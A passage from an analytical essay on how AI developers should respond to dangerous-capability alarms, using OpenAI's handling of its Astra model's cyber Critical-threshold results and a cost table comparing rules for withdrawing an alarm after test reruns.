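OpenAI's second decision came faster. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and added monitoring while it continued testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)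 reported the decision.

OpenAI had reason to doubt one of the later test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which models build attacks from known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in browser software made public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported before. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

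OpenAI's suspicion was reasonable, but the corrected test still showed cause for alarm. If the company had waited for certainty before tightening security, it would have worked on a Critical model for another 25 days under the old controls. However, these are OpenAI's own tests, and a company that sells AI models may welcome a reputation for having the most powerful one.

### The cost of alarms that nobody can withdraw

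Precautions also do harm. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. A company that can't use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems may leave them open to attackers. If false alarms do more harm than developers' critics assume, the right factor may be well below 20.

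A rule against ever withdrawing an alarm would be wasteful even if the factor is 20. In the running example, a sound test produces 180 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 models. The table compares that rule with others that lift the precautions once a model has passed a fixed number of reruns. The penalty is 1 for each safe model that stays restricted and 20 for each dangerous one that the developer treats as safe.

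| Rule after an alarm | Safe models still restricted | Dangerous models treated as safe | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never withdraw it | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Withdraw it after one pass | 8 | 18 | 368 |
| Withdraw it after two passes out of two | 15.2 | 1.8 | 51 |
| Withdraw it after three passes out of three | 21.7 | 0.2 | 25 |

Withdrawing an alarm after a single pass is much worse than never withdrawing it, but requiring three passes is better than either. These figures depend on the test's errors being unrelated from one run to the next. If the dangerous models that pass the first rerun also pass the others, as they might if the test has a fault like OPERA's cable, extra reruns don't help.

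Forbidding developers from ever withdrawing an alarm could also discourage testing. Suppose a developer is considering ten experimental tests, each of which wrongly flags 10% of safe models. If the tests' errors are independent, a safe model has a 65% chance of triggering at least one alarm. Under that rule, the developer might skip these tests or choose ones that rarely flag anything, and everyone would know less about the model.

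The developer has less reason to avoid testing if untested models need precautions too. With a starting probability of 0.2 and a factor of 20, an untested model needs precautions, and the developer can drop them only if the model passes a good test. The developer still has a reason to avoid testing models that seem unlikely to be dangerous. If the starting probability is 0.01, a model needs no precautions unless a test raises an alarm, which would bring the probability to 0.08. The developer can avoid precautions by not testing, so an outside body would have to require the test for those models.

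Very high estimates of the harm have a similar effect. If missing a dangerous model is more than 36 times as bad as restricting a safe one, even a pass on the sound test in the running example leaves the probability of danger too high to lift the precautions. No single result could then change what the developer does. The developer would have to build a more accurate test or run several independent ones, and know in advance how many passes would be enough.
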